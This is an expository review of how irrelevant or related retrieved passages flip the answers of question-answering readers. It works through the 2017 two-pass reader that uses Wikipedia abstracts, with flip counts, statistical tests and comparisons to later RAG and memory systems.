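# How irrelevant retrieved text changes the answers of question-answering systems

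## Retrieved text, readers and changed answers

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, usually a name, a date or a short phrase. Many such systems first search a collection such as Wikipedia or the web, and a model reads the retrieved text before it answers. The text often helps, because it can supply a fact that the model lacks or correct one that the model has wrong. But a model that would have answered correctly sometimes answers wrongly after reading extra text, and this can happen even when the text is irrelevant to the question. How far people can rely on these systems depends partly on how often that happens and whether anything prevents it.

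### Retrieving, then reading

*Retrieving and Reading*, a survey by Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two settings for answering questions from text. In machine reading comprehension, the model receives a question and a passage, while in open-domain question answering it receives only the question and the system has to find the text. Open-domain systems usually combine a retriever, which picks texts from a collection, with a reader, which produces an answer from the question and those texts.

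DrQA, which Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) described in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, was the first open-domain system to use a neural network as its reader. Its retriever compared the words and word pairs in the question with those in about five million Wikipedia articles, giving more weight to rare ones, and returned the five closest articles. Its reader was extractive, meaning that it could answer only with a span, a run of consecutive words from the text. For each word, the reader computed one score for the answer beginning there and another for the answer ending there, and it chose the span of at most sixteen words with the best combined score. On SQuAD, a test set of questions about Wikipedia, one of the five articles contained the answer for 77.8% of questions. For the rest, the reader still chose a span, even though none of the articles contained the answer.

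Most readers today are language models, which write an answer word by word instead of selecting one. Using a language model as the reader is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In its simplest form, the model receives one input containing an instruction, the retrieved documents and the question. Unlike DrQA's reader, language models also learn many facts during training, so they can answer many questions without any text. An answer that a model gives from its own parameters alone is its closed-book answer.

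DrQA's reader had to find its answer in the text it was given. A language model can also answer from memory, and retrieved text can displace a correct answer it remembers. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model asked which team Kaepernick, the American football player, had played for answered "San Francisco 49ers" with no text and "Not enough information" with retrieved text. Eight questions in that test went from right to wrong in this way, and the model was about six points more accurate closed-book, at 83.7%, than with retrieved text. Some of that gap probably comes from the instructions. With text present, the model was told to answer only from the text, and when given three true passages on other topics, it declined to answer 147 times out of 147. The closed-book runs needed a different instruction, so the six-point gap does not measure the effect of the text alone.

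### Test questions and scores

Much of the research draws its questions from three datasets.

- SQuAD holds 107,785 questions that online workers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, had the workers mark each answer as a span of the paragraph.
- TriviaQA holds 95,000 questions by trivia enthusiasts, for which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, gathered documents afterwards by automatic search.
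- Natural Questions consists of real, anonymised Google queries; Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, in *Natural Questions*, had annotators mark the answer on a Wikipedia page, where the page held one.

Rajpurkar's group also defined the two scores that most of these benchmarks still use. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer once punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the" are gone. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer:

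F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and the system answers "movement of the monsoon trough". Scoring ignores "the", so the answer has four words, two of which are in the reference. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2, and F1 is 0.67. EM is zero. People lose marks in the same way. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against the others', they got 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1, and most of the mismatches came from optional extra words.

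Counting changed answers requires marking each one right or wrong, so any marking errors affect the count. EM gives a yes-or-no verdict, while F1 needs a cut-off to do so. But EM can register a change when only the wording differs. If the reference is "President Roosevelt" and a reader gives that answer, then answers "Roosevelt" when given more text, its score drops from one to zero. Many recent experiments therefore accept any answer that contains the reference. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this rule, which accepts "George Washington" where the reference is "Washington". As *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) points out, the rule still rejects "Roosevelt" in the earlier example, because the shorter name does not contain the longer one. It also accepts a rambling answer that includes the right name along with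 false statements. The main alternative is to have a strong language model judge each answer. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) reports that these judgments agree closely with human ones, but are costly and introduce the judging model's biases.

### Counting changed answers

Suppose a reader answers the same questions twice, once without some piece of text and once with it, and nothing else differs. An answer flip is a change between a correct and an incorrect answer under these conditions. A flip from incorrect to correct is a correction, and a flip from correct to incorrect is a corruption. Every other question either stayed right or stayed wrong. Here is an invented result for 100 questions:

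| | Right with the text | Wrong with the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right without the text** | 52 stayed right | 8 corruptions | 60 |
| **Wrong without the text** | 10 corrections | 30 stayed wrong | 40 |
| **Total** | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Accuracy rises only from 60% to 62%, but 18 answers flipped, 10 from wrong to right (corrections) and 8 from right to wrong (corruptions). The change in accuracy is the difference between these two counts, so it barely limits the size of either. The same accuracy figures could have come from 2 corrections and no corruptions, or from 40 corrections and 38 corruptions. The risk to a correct answer is 13%, because 8 of the 60 answers that the reader had right to begin with were corrupted. Dividing by all the questions instead gives 8%, which understates that risk.

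Real measurements show the same cancelling. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of meaningless made-up strings in front of exam and trivia questions. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was unchanged to one decimal place. On the tenth of questions with the largest drops, its chance of a right answer fell by an average of 19.7 points, after a correction for random variation between runs. The corresponding drop for the newer GPT-5.5 was 10.0 points, while its overall accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

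Real retrieved passages usually improve the average score, but the answers to some questions still get worse. Dado and colleagues compared the answers of a ten-billion-parameter model with and without Wikipedia passages on three datasets. The passages raised the average score on all three. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page, over 30% of the answers scored lower with the passages than without. Not all of those are corruptions, because the scores measured similarity to the reference answer on a continuous scale, and an answer can score slightly lower and still be correct.

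The table can also be used to compare retrievers, one step earlier in the process. Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, use it to study what happens when a newer retriever replaces an older one. Their cells record whether each retriever found a relevant passage. They call the losses negative flips, a term Yan and colleagues defined in 2021 for cases that an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong. Here, a negative flip does not necessarily mean a wrong answer, because it only records a failure to find a relevant passage. On Natural Questions, with ten passages per question, one replacement found a relevant passage for 1,422 questions where the old retriever had found none, but missed on 63 where the old retriever had found one.

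The table doesn't show changes from one wrong answer to another. If the right answer is Marseille and the text moves the reader from Paris to Lyon, the question still counts as one that stayed wrong. All 30 of the answers that stayed wrong in the invented result above could have changed in this way without affecting the counts. The table also doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers. A change from the right team to "Not enough information" counts as a corruption, just like a change to the wrong team, and a change from a wrong answer to a refusal counts as no change, though most users would presumably prefer the refusal.

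### Kinds of supplied text

A corruption means different things depending on what the text contained. Take the question "Which river flows through Vienna?" and four invented passages:

| Kind of text | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | The evidence for the correct answer | "The Danube flows through Vienna before it reaches Bratislava." |
| Related but uninformative | The question's topic or entities, but no evidence about the answer | "Writers and chess players filled Vienna's coffee houses in the 1890s." |
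| Unrelated | No shared topic or entity | "Bread dough rises faster in a warm kitchen." |
| Misleading | Support for a wrong answer | "Vienna stands on the Elbe, which carries most of the city's freight." |

The passages about coffee houses and bread dough are both distractors, meaning irrelevant passages in the reader's input, because neither gives any evidence about the river. If a reader switches to "the Elbe" after the misleading passage, it has used the text it received, as its builders intended, and the error comes from the source, whereas a switch after the bread dough passage is the reader's own error. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) propose that relevant text should improve a robust reader's answers and irrelevant text should not make them worse.

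The kinds are not sharply separated. One example in *The Distracting Effect* pairs the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born with a sentence giving his eldest son's birth date. The sentence is true and, read carefully, supports no wrong answer, but it puts a date next to the name Lincoln. In a similar example from Yoran and colleagues, the language model Llama-2-13B correctly answered who plays Jason on the television series *General Hospital* when it was given no text. It answered incorrectly after the retriever supplied a passage about an actor whose own first name is Jason and who played a character called Cooper. The passage is related but uninformative by the definitions above, yet a hasty reader could find a wrong answer in it.

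Experimenters often identify gold passages by searching for the answer string, but a passage can contain the string without evidence for the answer. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a question asking which 1961 film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. A sentence that names *The Guns of Navarone* and its director contains the answer but doesn't mention the campaign. They found that documents containing the answer string did answer the question a little over 75% of the time.

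Papers do not agree on terms for these kinds of text, and "irrelevant" causes the most confusion. Amiraz and colleagues use it for every passage that neither states nor implies the correct answer, which includes the Lincoln's son example and passages that suggest a wrong answer. In the training data of Yoran and colleagues, irrelevant passages are low-ranked search results or passages fetched for a different question. This definition is based on where the text came from, and a low-ranked result may well contain the answer. "Distracting" is nearly as loose. Mazuryk and colleagues use it for highly ranked passages without the answer, while the labelling rules in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) apply it both to text that contradicts the correct answer and to text that merely mentions the right entities. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) uses "semantic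 noise" for off-topic documents and "supportive noise" for on-topic documents that lack the answer.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the division into golden, counterfactual, related, irrelevant and random text as now standard. That seems optimistic, given the variety above and the different uses of "related". For a question about the capital of Germany, its related text is "The capital of France is Paris", which repeats the form of the question with another country. For the same question, *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) gives "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", which repeats much less of the question.

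How "irrelevant" is defined can reverse a finding. Kukreja and colleagues report how much each kind of text changed the raw score that a model gives to "Berlin" as the next word after "The capital of Germany is". The sentence about France's capital raised the score by 1.8, apparently by serving as a worked example of the task, and "Computers are useful" lowered it by 1.1. Kukreja and colleagues class only the sentence about computers as irrelevant. Both sentences are irrelevant under the definition in *The Distracting Effect*, and averaging their effects would show irrelevant text slightly raising the score.

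## How the 2017 two-pass reader uses encyclopedia abstracts

DrQA searched Wikipedia for a text that contained the answer. Outside text can also help when the document already contains the answer but leaves out a fact needed to recognise it. Weissenborn, Kočiský and Dyer (2017), in *Dynamic Integration of Background Knowledge in Neural NLU Systems*, built a reader that fetches such facts for each question. In their example, someone told that King Farouk signed his resignation can infer that "King Farouk signed his abdication" only if they know that an abdication is a king's resignation. Most neural networks of the time could get such facts only from their training data, which never cover everything and go out of date.

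Much larger language models have since replaced networks like the 2017 reader, but the reader is simple enough that one can trace an irrelevant sentence through its calculation, from retrieval to the point where the sentence can affect the answer.

The reader takes background from Wikipedia abstracts and from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts. The abstracts come from articles about possible answers. Simple rules turn ConceptNet's three-part facts, such as (abdication, is a, resignation), into sentences called assertions. The reader keeps up to 50 assertions that link a term in the question to a term in the document, giving priority to those with rare terms. It processes the document, the question, the assertions and the abstracts in that order, although the order made little difference in preliminary experiments.

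### How each reading changes the word vectors

The network represents every word as a vector, a list of 300 numbers for SQuAD and, because memory was limited, 150 for TriviaQA. The starting vector combines one learned beforehand from large amounts of other text with one computed from the word's letters. It doesn't depend on context, so "bank" starts with the same vector in a text about rivers as in one about loans. Each of the four readings then revises the vectors in three steps.

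The network first encodes each text. It looks up the current vector of every word, adds a marker for which reading is under way, and passes the sequence through a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network). A BiLSTM processes the text in both directions, so its output at each position depends on the words before and after. Another layer combines the numbers in each output and sets any negative results to zero. The result at position k is called x_k.

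Next, the network gathers everything the reading produced about a given word w:

e_read = max { x_k : the word at position k has the same lemma as w }

A lemma is a word's dictionary form, so "island" and "islands" count as the same word. Max-pooling takes the maximum of each number in the vector separately, across every matching position in every text of that reading.

Finally, the network blends the pooled vector with the old one:

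u = sigmoid(W · [e_old, e_read] + b)

e_new = u · e_old + (1 − u) · e_read

Here e_old is the vector of w before the reading and e_new is the vector after it. The brackets join e_old and e_read end to end, W and b are numbers that the network learns in training, and the sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1. The update gate, u, holds one fraction for each number in the vector, and the products in the last line multiply the numbers position by position. The closer a fraction is to 1, the more e_new keeps the old value instead of the newly read one. Training starts with b at 1, which makes u about 0.73 if the other term is near zero, so the early revisions are small.

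In an invented example with two-number vectors, the word "island" has the old vector (0.5, 0.3), a new text yields (0.2, 0.9), and the gate is (0.8, 0.5). The first number becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44 and the second 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.60. Every occurrence of "island" in the question and the document now has the vector (0.44, 0.60).

An extractive reader selects the answer. It runs another BiLSTM over the revised word vectors of the question and document, then selects a span much as DrQA's reader does. Its input does not include the assertions or abstracts, which affect the answer only through the word vectors. Because the answer is always a span of the document, an abstract can change which span scores highest but cannot supply a name that the document lacks.

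### The second pass

The reader cannot fetch abstracts about possible answers until it has some, so it answers each question twice. In the first pass it reads the document, the question and the assertions, and ranks spans of the document as candidate answers. It then gathers the abstracts:

- It takes the 16 highest-ranked candidates.
- For each one it finds the three Wikipedia entries to which links with that wording most often lead. One entry would not be enough, because many names are ambiguous.
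- From the abstract of each entry it keeps the first 50 tokens.

In the second pass, the reader also processes these abstracts, updates the word vectors again, and computes its final prediction, which may differ from its first.

One question in the paper asks which island Prince Philip was born on. The candidates included Denmark, Corfu, Greece and Vanuatu. The reader ranked Denmark first before it used the abstracts, and Corfu, the correct answer, first afterwards. The opening of Corfu's abstract describes Corfu as an island but doesn't mention Philip, while Denmark's describes a country.

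The second pass adds at most 48 abstracts (16 × 3) of 50 tokens each, or 2,400 tokens. On TriviaQA, the reader uses up to six paragraphs of up to 600 tokens each from the documents, or 3,600 tokens in all, so the abstracts can increase the amount of text by two-thirds.

Most of the abstract text has to concern wrong answers. If the 16 candidates name 16 different things, at most one is right, so at least 45 of the 48 abstracts (2,250 of the 2,400 tokens) belong to wrong candidates. Even the three abstracts for the right candidate usually describe different things that share its name. The share of text belonging to wrong candidates is lower when several candidates are variants of the right answer, such as "Corfu" and "island of Corfu", and 100% when the right answer isn't among the 16.

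An abstract about a wrong candidate can still be relevant. The one about Denmark, for example, is evidence against Denmark as the answer. But the reader looks up abstracts by the candidate's wording alone, so it would fetch the same three abstracts for "Corfu" whether the question was about Philip's birthplace or Corfu's exports. Weissenborn and colleagues acknowledge that fetching several entries per candidate leaves the network to pick out what is relevant.

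### Where irrelevant text can enter

The network has no step that judges whether an abstract bears on the question, and two parts of the calculation let irrelevant text through.

The reader pools all occurrences of a word across all the abstracts by taking the maximum of each number in their vectors. Suppose that a second abstract, on Vanuatu, also contains the word "island", and that the encoder gives it (0.7, 0.1) there. The pooled vector changes from (0.2, 0.9) to (0.7, 0.9). With the same gate as before, the new vector for "island" is (0.54, 0.60) instead of (0.44, 0.60), both in the question and throughout the document. The encoder handles each abstract separately, so adding one can raise a number in the pooled vector but cannot lower it. An average would reduce the effect of one stray occurrence among many useful ones, but with a maximum that occurrence can set the value, and each added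 abstract is another chance for this to happen.

Ambiguous names are a particular problem because pooling can merge their different meanings into one vector. If "Mercury" is a candidate, its three entries might be the planet, the chemical element and the Roman god, and all three abstracts would contain the word. Common words such as "of" and "is" occur in almost any abstract, so even an abstract on an unrelated subject can alter some of the vectors the network uses to read the question.

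The other weak point is the gate, which works on one word at a time and takes only that word's old vector and its pooled vector as input. Pooling has already merged the abstracts by then, so the gate cannot filter out one abstract and keep another. If an irrelevant abstract supplied the largest value for an entry in the vector, the gate can block that value only by keeping the old value for that entry.

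The network may still learn to be somewhat selective. It reads the question before the abstracts, so the vectors it uses to encode them already contain some information from the question, and training favors gates that let useful text through. How well this works has to be tested. When Weissenborn and colleagues inspected 25 answers that changed in the second pass, 11 of the changes were corruptions.

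### Benchmark scores

Weissenborn and colleagues measured F1 on development data after adding each kind of text. TriviaQA has two versions, one with documents from Wikipedia and one with documents from the web.

| Texts used to revise the word vectors | TriviaQA Wikipedia | TriviaQA Web | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 65.0 | 75.9 |
| Document and question | 65.5 | 68.7 | 78.6 |
| Document, question and assertions | 67.1 | 70.3 | 79.7 |
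| Document, question, assertions and abstracts | 69.5 | 72.7 | 79.7 |

The abstracts added 2.4 points on both versions of TriviaQA and nothing on SQuAD. The largest gain on all three came from revising the vectors with only the question and document. On the TriviaQA test data, the full system scored 69.9 and 72.8, about a point above the best earlier results. On SQuAD it was well behind the leading systems, which scored about 87. The figures are the best of three training runs, but the runs differed by less than a point, so the gain from abstracts on TriviaQA is probably not due to chance.

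On SQuAD, corrections and corruptions may have cancelled out, but the paper gives no counts that would settle this.

The system with revised vectors does more computation than the baseline, which alone might explain its higher scores. To check, Weissenborn and colleagues gave the baseline a second BiLSTM layer, making it about as large as the version that revises its vectors using the question and document. The extra layer did not improve the score, which rules out size as the reason for the gain in the second row of the table but doesn't test the effect of the abstracts. The natural control for the abstracts would be to replace each one with the abstract of an unrelated entry and see how much of the 2.4 points remained, but the paper doesn't include this test.

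### Tests of whether the content matters

Weissenborn and colleagues did test the assertions more closely, by withholding them at test time from a reader trained with them. Its F1 on SQuAD fell by 4 points, much more than the 1.1 points the assertions had added, leaving it about three points below a reader trained without them. Training had evidently made the reader dependent on the assertions, but this doesn't show that it used the facts in them. The type of assertion that mattered most overall merely states that two terms are related, and Weissenborn and colleagues think it helped mainly by connecting distant parts of the texts.

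A better test of content used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. At test time the experimenters swapped "synonym" and "antonym" in the assertions. In one pair, one sentence mentions the net cost of operations and the other the gross cost. The system answered "contradiction" when given the assertion that "gross" is an antonym of "net", and "entailment" when "antonym" was changed to "synonym". On pairs with a synonym or antonym assertion, the swap lowered performance by about 10% for both a simple BiLSTM and ESIM, a more elaborate network designed for this task.

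So the system responds to the content of the assertions. But the swapped assertions are misleading, and the test included no question answering, Wikipedia abstracts or irrelevant text. A system could respond correctly to every such swap and still give a wrong answer because of an irrelevant sentence.

### Later readers of background text

Later designs are more selective about which background text influences the answer. Mihaylov and Frank (2018), in *Knowledgeable Reader*, criticised the 2017 system for passing on knowledge only implicitly, through words that share a lemma. Their reader gives every retrieved fact a separate weight for each word of the text, so one can see which facts contributed to an answer. On children's stories with a missing word to fill in, accuracy rose from 64.8% to 67.6% where the word was a common noun and from 70.3% to 71.4% where it was a name. However, the weights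 always sum to one. If none of the facts is relevant, the irrelevant ones still share the full weight, and their weighted sum makes up a fixed half of the enriched vector. The final score offers some protection because it also includes a comparison of question and story without any facts.

Background text can also be filtered before the model reads it. *Improving Question Answering with External Knowledge* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of adding such text for multiple-choice science questions, one with this filtering and one without. It uses BERT, a Google language model that reads the question, an answer option and up to 50 supporting sentences together. The researchers linked noun phrases in the questions and options to Wikipedia articles, using the other concepts present to decide, for example, whether "Mercury" meant the planet or the element. They then collected sentences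 about these concepts. The first method appended the sentences directly to the supporting text, much as the 2017 reader takes in every abstract it fetches. The second added them to the collection of science texts that a search engine consulted, so a sentence reached BERT only if it matched the words of the question and option well enough.

Direct appending generally did no better than enriching the collection, though the paper gives no figures for direct appending. With the enriched collection, accuracy rose on all three question sets, for example from 73.2% to 74.7% on the easier school exam questions and from 65.0% to 67.0% on OpenBookQA. Only about a fifth of the sentences the search engine selected came from Wikipedia.

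Matching words is a crude test of relevance, and some of the remaining errors seem to result from it. When asked when revolution happens, the model chose "the sun orbits the earth", probably because those words often occurred together in the retrieved sentences, as Pan and colleagues suggest. They don't report what the model answered without the Wikipedia sentences, so the retrieved text may not have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

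*Contextualized Representations Using Textual Encyclopedic Knowledge* (Joshi, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest successor to the 2017 reader. The system takes sentences from the Wikipedia pages of entities that the question and passage mention, and ranks them by how many words and short phrases they share with the question. It adds the highest-ranked sentences to the same input as the question and passage, each labelled with the title of its page. The reader is RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, which can relate every word of the input to every other. The system doesn't merge the occurrences of a word beforehand, so "Mercury" can have different vectors in different sentences. As in 2017, the answer must be a span of the passage.

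On TriviaQA, this reader scored 1.6 to 3.1 F1 points higher than comparable models without background, depending on model size and dataset version. In the Wikipedia version, the background sentences contained the answer string for three-quarters of the questions on which it did better. Joshi and colleagues don't report a similar analysis of the questions on which it did worse.

### Background that does not help

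Joshi and colleagues did not test their reader with unrelated background either, but one of their experiments provides related evidence. It varied how the 512 input tokens were divided. With 384 tokens for the question and passage and no background, F1 on TriviaQA Wikipedia was 72.4. Adding 128 tokens of background raised it to 74.2, but with 384 tokens of background and only 128 for the question and passage, it fell to 68.1. This drop cannot be attributed to the background alone, because the reader also saw much less of the passage at a time.

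The results on RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese schools, are more informative. Many RACE passages are fiction, so Wikipedia has little useful background for them. When the smaller model received background only during training on the questions and at test time, it scored 1.5 points lower than without background. Extra pretraining on texts that included background almost eliminated the loss. This is consistent with the idea that a reader can learn to ignore unhelpful text, though adding background again left less room for the passages.

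In *How Additional Knowledge can Improve Natural Language Commonsense Question Answering?*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) added sentences from how-to guides to questions from PIQA, where a model picks the better of two ways to do a practical task, and counted the answers that changed. With BERT, 359 wrong answers became right and 166 right answers became wrong. Not all of these are strictly answer flips, because the best model had also trained on the guides, so the supplied text was not the only change. RoBERTa, which was more accurate to begin with, fell from 79.4% to 78.2% on the test questions when it received the sentences. Mitra and colleagues concluded that the retrieved text distracted RoBERTa and was less useful than what it had learned in pretraining.

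In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the missing control with unrelated background, but on a related kind of system, language models that take in facts from a database, mostly as vectors instead of text. They retrained five such models with randomly chosen facts in place of the matching ones, and the models generally did about as well. LUKE, a model with special vectors for Wikipedia entities, scored 92.34 F1 on SQuAD with matching facts, 92.39 with random facts and 92.33 with random numbers in place of facts.

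This makes it risky to credit the 2017 reader's 2.4-point gain from abstracts to their content, since nobody has tested it with other text. The comparison is loose because none of the five models reads abstracts. The result also doesn't mean that random facts are harmless to every reader. The models of Fu and colleagues received random facts throughout training as well as at test time, so they could learn to ignore them. The 2017 reader was trained on mostly useful background, so its training did less to encourage this.

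Language models can now answer in two passes without any special architecture. In *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B drafted answers to 25,870 questions from memory, then revised each draft after reading five Wikipedia passages. Depending on the retriever, revision corrected between 9.32% and 13.42% of all drafts and changed between 3.05% and 3.33% from right to wrong. Since 47.38% of the drafts were right, revision made about 6% to 7% of the right drafts wrong.

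## What inspection of individual changed answers shows

Weissenborn and colleagues introduce their manual analysis of changed answers with a question about Prince Philip's birthplace. The second pass changed the answer from Denmark to Corfu, and they point out that Corfu's abstract clearly describes it as an island.

This support is fairly weak, because the abstract for Vanuatu, another candidate, describes it as an island nation. The word "island" alone could therefore hardly have decided between Corfu and Vanuatu. The abstracts may have helped the reader reject Denmark and Greece, which they describe as countries, and the document itself may have led it to choose Corfu over Vanuatu.

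### The 25 changes

In the August 2018 revision of the paper, Weissenborn and colleagues report on 25 changes like this one. They noted whether each was a correction or a corruption, and whether the abstracts contained information that should have helped the reader find the correct answer.

| | Helpful information in the abstracts | No obvious information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Corrections** | 11 | 3 | 14 |
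| **Corruptions** | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| **Total** | 14 | 11 | 25 |

Weissenborn and colleagues took the eight corruptions with no obvious information as a sign that the reader had trouble with "unrelated background information". They probably meant "unrelated" loosely, because the abstracts describe candidate answers from a document about the question's subject, so many of the abstracts were presumably related but uninformative.

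In the other three corruptions, the abstract of the correct answer contained plausibly relevant information, but the reader still switched to a wrong answer. The paper therefore documents no corruption caused by persuasive evidence for a wrong answer, though it doesn't rule such corruptions out. For example, if a question asks for an island, the word "island" might occur in the abstract of a wrong candidate but not in the first 50 tokens of the right candidate's abstract. That would favor the wrong answer, yet an inspector might well record no obvious information.

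No visible evidence explains 11 of the 25 changes (three corrections and eight corruptions). The three corrections are a reason not to assume that the abstracts informed every answer that improved. If uninformative text merely disturbs the reader's scores, some answers will become right by luck, but more will become wrong, because replacing a right answer always produces an error and replacing a wrong one usually does too. Such a disturbance would be expected to produce about this ratio of corruptions to corrections, though the numbers are too small to establish that it was the cause.

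Weissenborn and colleagues came to the more favorable conclusion that the reader uses background knowledge sensibly, citing its tendency to use reinforcing information about candidates. That description fits the 11 supported corrections but not the other 14 changes, of which 11 had no visible support and three went against the support that was there.

### How much weight the counts can bear

The 14-to-11 split between corrections and corruptions is close to even. If the second pass were equally likely to do either, a split at least this uneven would occur about 69% of the time (exact two-sided sign test). These 25 cases alone can't show that the abstracts did more good than harm. The evidence for that is the rise in F1 on the full development sets.

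The share of corruptions with no obvious information is also uncertain. Eight of 11 is 73%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 94%, so such cases could be a minority of the reader's corruptions or nearly all of them.

The link between helpful information and the direction of the change is somewhat firmer. Helpful information was present for 79% of the corrections and 27% of the corruptions, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables like this one, gives p = 0.017. However, this result depends on a few judgments about what counts as obvious or plausibly relevant. If a second inspector had found helpful information in two of the eight corruptions where the first found none, p would rise to about 0.12. The paper mentions no second annotator and no attempt to hide the outcome from whoever judged the abstracts. Knowing that the reader chose an answer makes it easier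 to see support for that answer in a text.

There are several other gaps:

- Weissenborn and colleagues give no rule for choosing the 25 changes.
- They report no repeat of the inspection with another training run. Two runs can have the same average score and still get different questions wrong.
- They don't make clear whether the answers before and after the abstracts came from one trained network or two. Two separately trained networks would disagree on some questions even with identical text, which could account for some of the changes with no visible evidence.

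The 25 changes and the 2.4-point gain on TriviaQA allow a rough estimate of how many answers flipped in all. If the 14-to-11 ratio of corrected to corrupted answers held across all flips, every 25 flips would yield a net gain of three right answers, or 0.12 per flip. A net gain of 2.4 points would then require flips on 2.4 / 0.12 = 20% of the questions, with 11.2% corrected and 8.8% corrupted. For comparison, the Llama model that revised its drafts in *Return or Revise?* flipped between about 12% and 17% of its answers.

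The 20% is an illustration, not an estimate. The 2.4-point gain is in F1, which can rise because an answer overlaps more with the reference without changing from wrong to right. The 25 changes may also not be representative, and the result is sensitive to the ratio of corrections to corruptions. With 15 corrections and 10 corruptions, the same calculation gives 12% of questions, and with 13 and 12 it gives 60%.

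### A second reading without outside text

Some answers would probably change in a second pass even if it added no new text. *Answer Span Correction in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Gangi Reddy, Sultan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that makes such a second pass. One network selects an answer from a passage. A second, the corrector, receives the same question and passage with the first answer marked, and selects a span again. Both are versions of RoBERTa, which Joshi and colleagues also used as their reader.

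The corrector's main purpose was to fix answers with the wrong boundaries, such as "Freshwater algal blooms are the result of an excess of nutrients" where the reference is "an excess of nutrients, particularly some phosphates". To train it, Gangi Reddy and colleagues split the training questions into five parts and collected answers to each part from a reader trained on the other four. They then marked the reader's two highest-scoring wrong answers in each passage and taught the corrector to replace them with the right one. In other examples they marked the right answer, so that the corrector also learned when to keep an answer. The second pass of the 2017 reader, by contrast, doesn't receive the first answer as something to keep or reject, so even when that answer was right, the second pass has to find it again.

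On 3,456 answerable development questions from Natural Questions, the corrector altered 450 answers, or 13%:

| | Right after correction | Wrong after correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 45 | 43 |
| **Wrong before** | 109 | 253 |

In 45 cases the answer changed but stayed right, which can happen because some questions have several reference answers. The corrector replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 43 cases, between 9% and 10% of its changes. Those 43 were about 2% of the roughly 2,100 answers the first reader had got right, given its score of about 61% EM.

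Many of these corruptions may be trivial. Gangi Reddy and colleagues give two examples. In one, the corrector changed "in the retina" to "retina" as the location of the cones in the eye. In the other, it added "(born 1948)" to a singer's name. EM counts both as changes from right to wrong, though most people would accept either version of each answer. The corrections were often of the same kind. The largest group, with 62 cases, removed unnecessary words from an answer that contained the reference.

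The 2017 paper doesn't explain how its inspectors decided that an answer was right, so a few of its 25 changes could also have been differences in wording. The Prince Philip example, in which the answer changed from one place to another, suggests that most were more substantial.

Over half of the corrector's changes, 253 of 450, replaced one wrong answer with another. The 2017 sample from Weissenborn and colleagues contains no such changes, since all 25 are either corrections (14) or corruptions (11). A random draw of 25 changed answers would almost certainly have included some, unless the 2017 reader behaved very differently. Weissenborn and colleagues therefore probably chose to inspect only flips between right and wrong answers. That is reasonable, but it means that 11 in 25 is the share of flips that were corruptions, not the share of all changed answers.

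The corrector is a separately trained network with a narrower task, so its 2% can't be subtracted from another system's corruption rate. A closer control would be to run the 2017 reader again with the abstracts left blank. Weissenborn and colleagues don't report such a run, so we can't tell how many of the 25 answers would have changed anyway.

### Nine lost answers in a conversation memory

*ContextFact* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) inspects changed answers in more detail, using a memory system for chat assistants. In this system, a language model turns long conversations into facts and entity records. Each fact describes one event, plan or preference together with its context. Each entity record gathers what several conversations contain about one person, object or event. For each question, the system retrieves facts, either alone or with entity records, and a reader model answers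 from them.

Huang and colleagues tested this on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations between two people. With Qwen3.5-27B as the reader, adding entity records to the facts raised accuracy on 1,540 questions from 85.32% to 86.49%, as judged by another language model. That small gain was the balance of 68 corrections and 50 corruptions. On the 96 questions that require some background knowledge as well as the conversation, accuracy fell from 54.17% to 51.04%, with six corrections and nine corruptions. (LoCoMo calls these questions "open-domain", but the term has nothing to do with searching an open collection, as it did for DrQA.)

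A nine-to-six split (sign test, p = 0.61) is no stronger as evidence of harm than a 14-to-11 split is as evidence of benefit. When Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other readers and the same stored notes, the records didn't lower any reader's score on these 96 questions. Their analysis is valuable for its individual cases, since it includes the relevant notes, the source dialogue and the answers for all nine corruptions.

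In five of the nine, the reader looked for a stated answer when it should have inferred one. One question was whether Calvin, a musician, would enjoy performing at the Hollywood Bowl. The notes say that he loves big stages and connecting with a crowd. With the facts alone, the reader answered that he would love it. With the entity records added, it answered that no information was available, although one of those records also described large stages and a strong connection with the crowd. In another case, the question was which country Calvin and a friend want to meet in, and the reader's answer changed from the USA to Boston.

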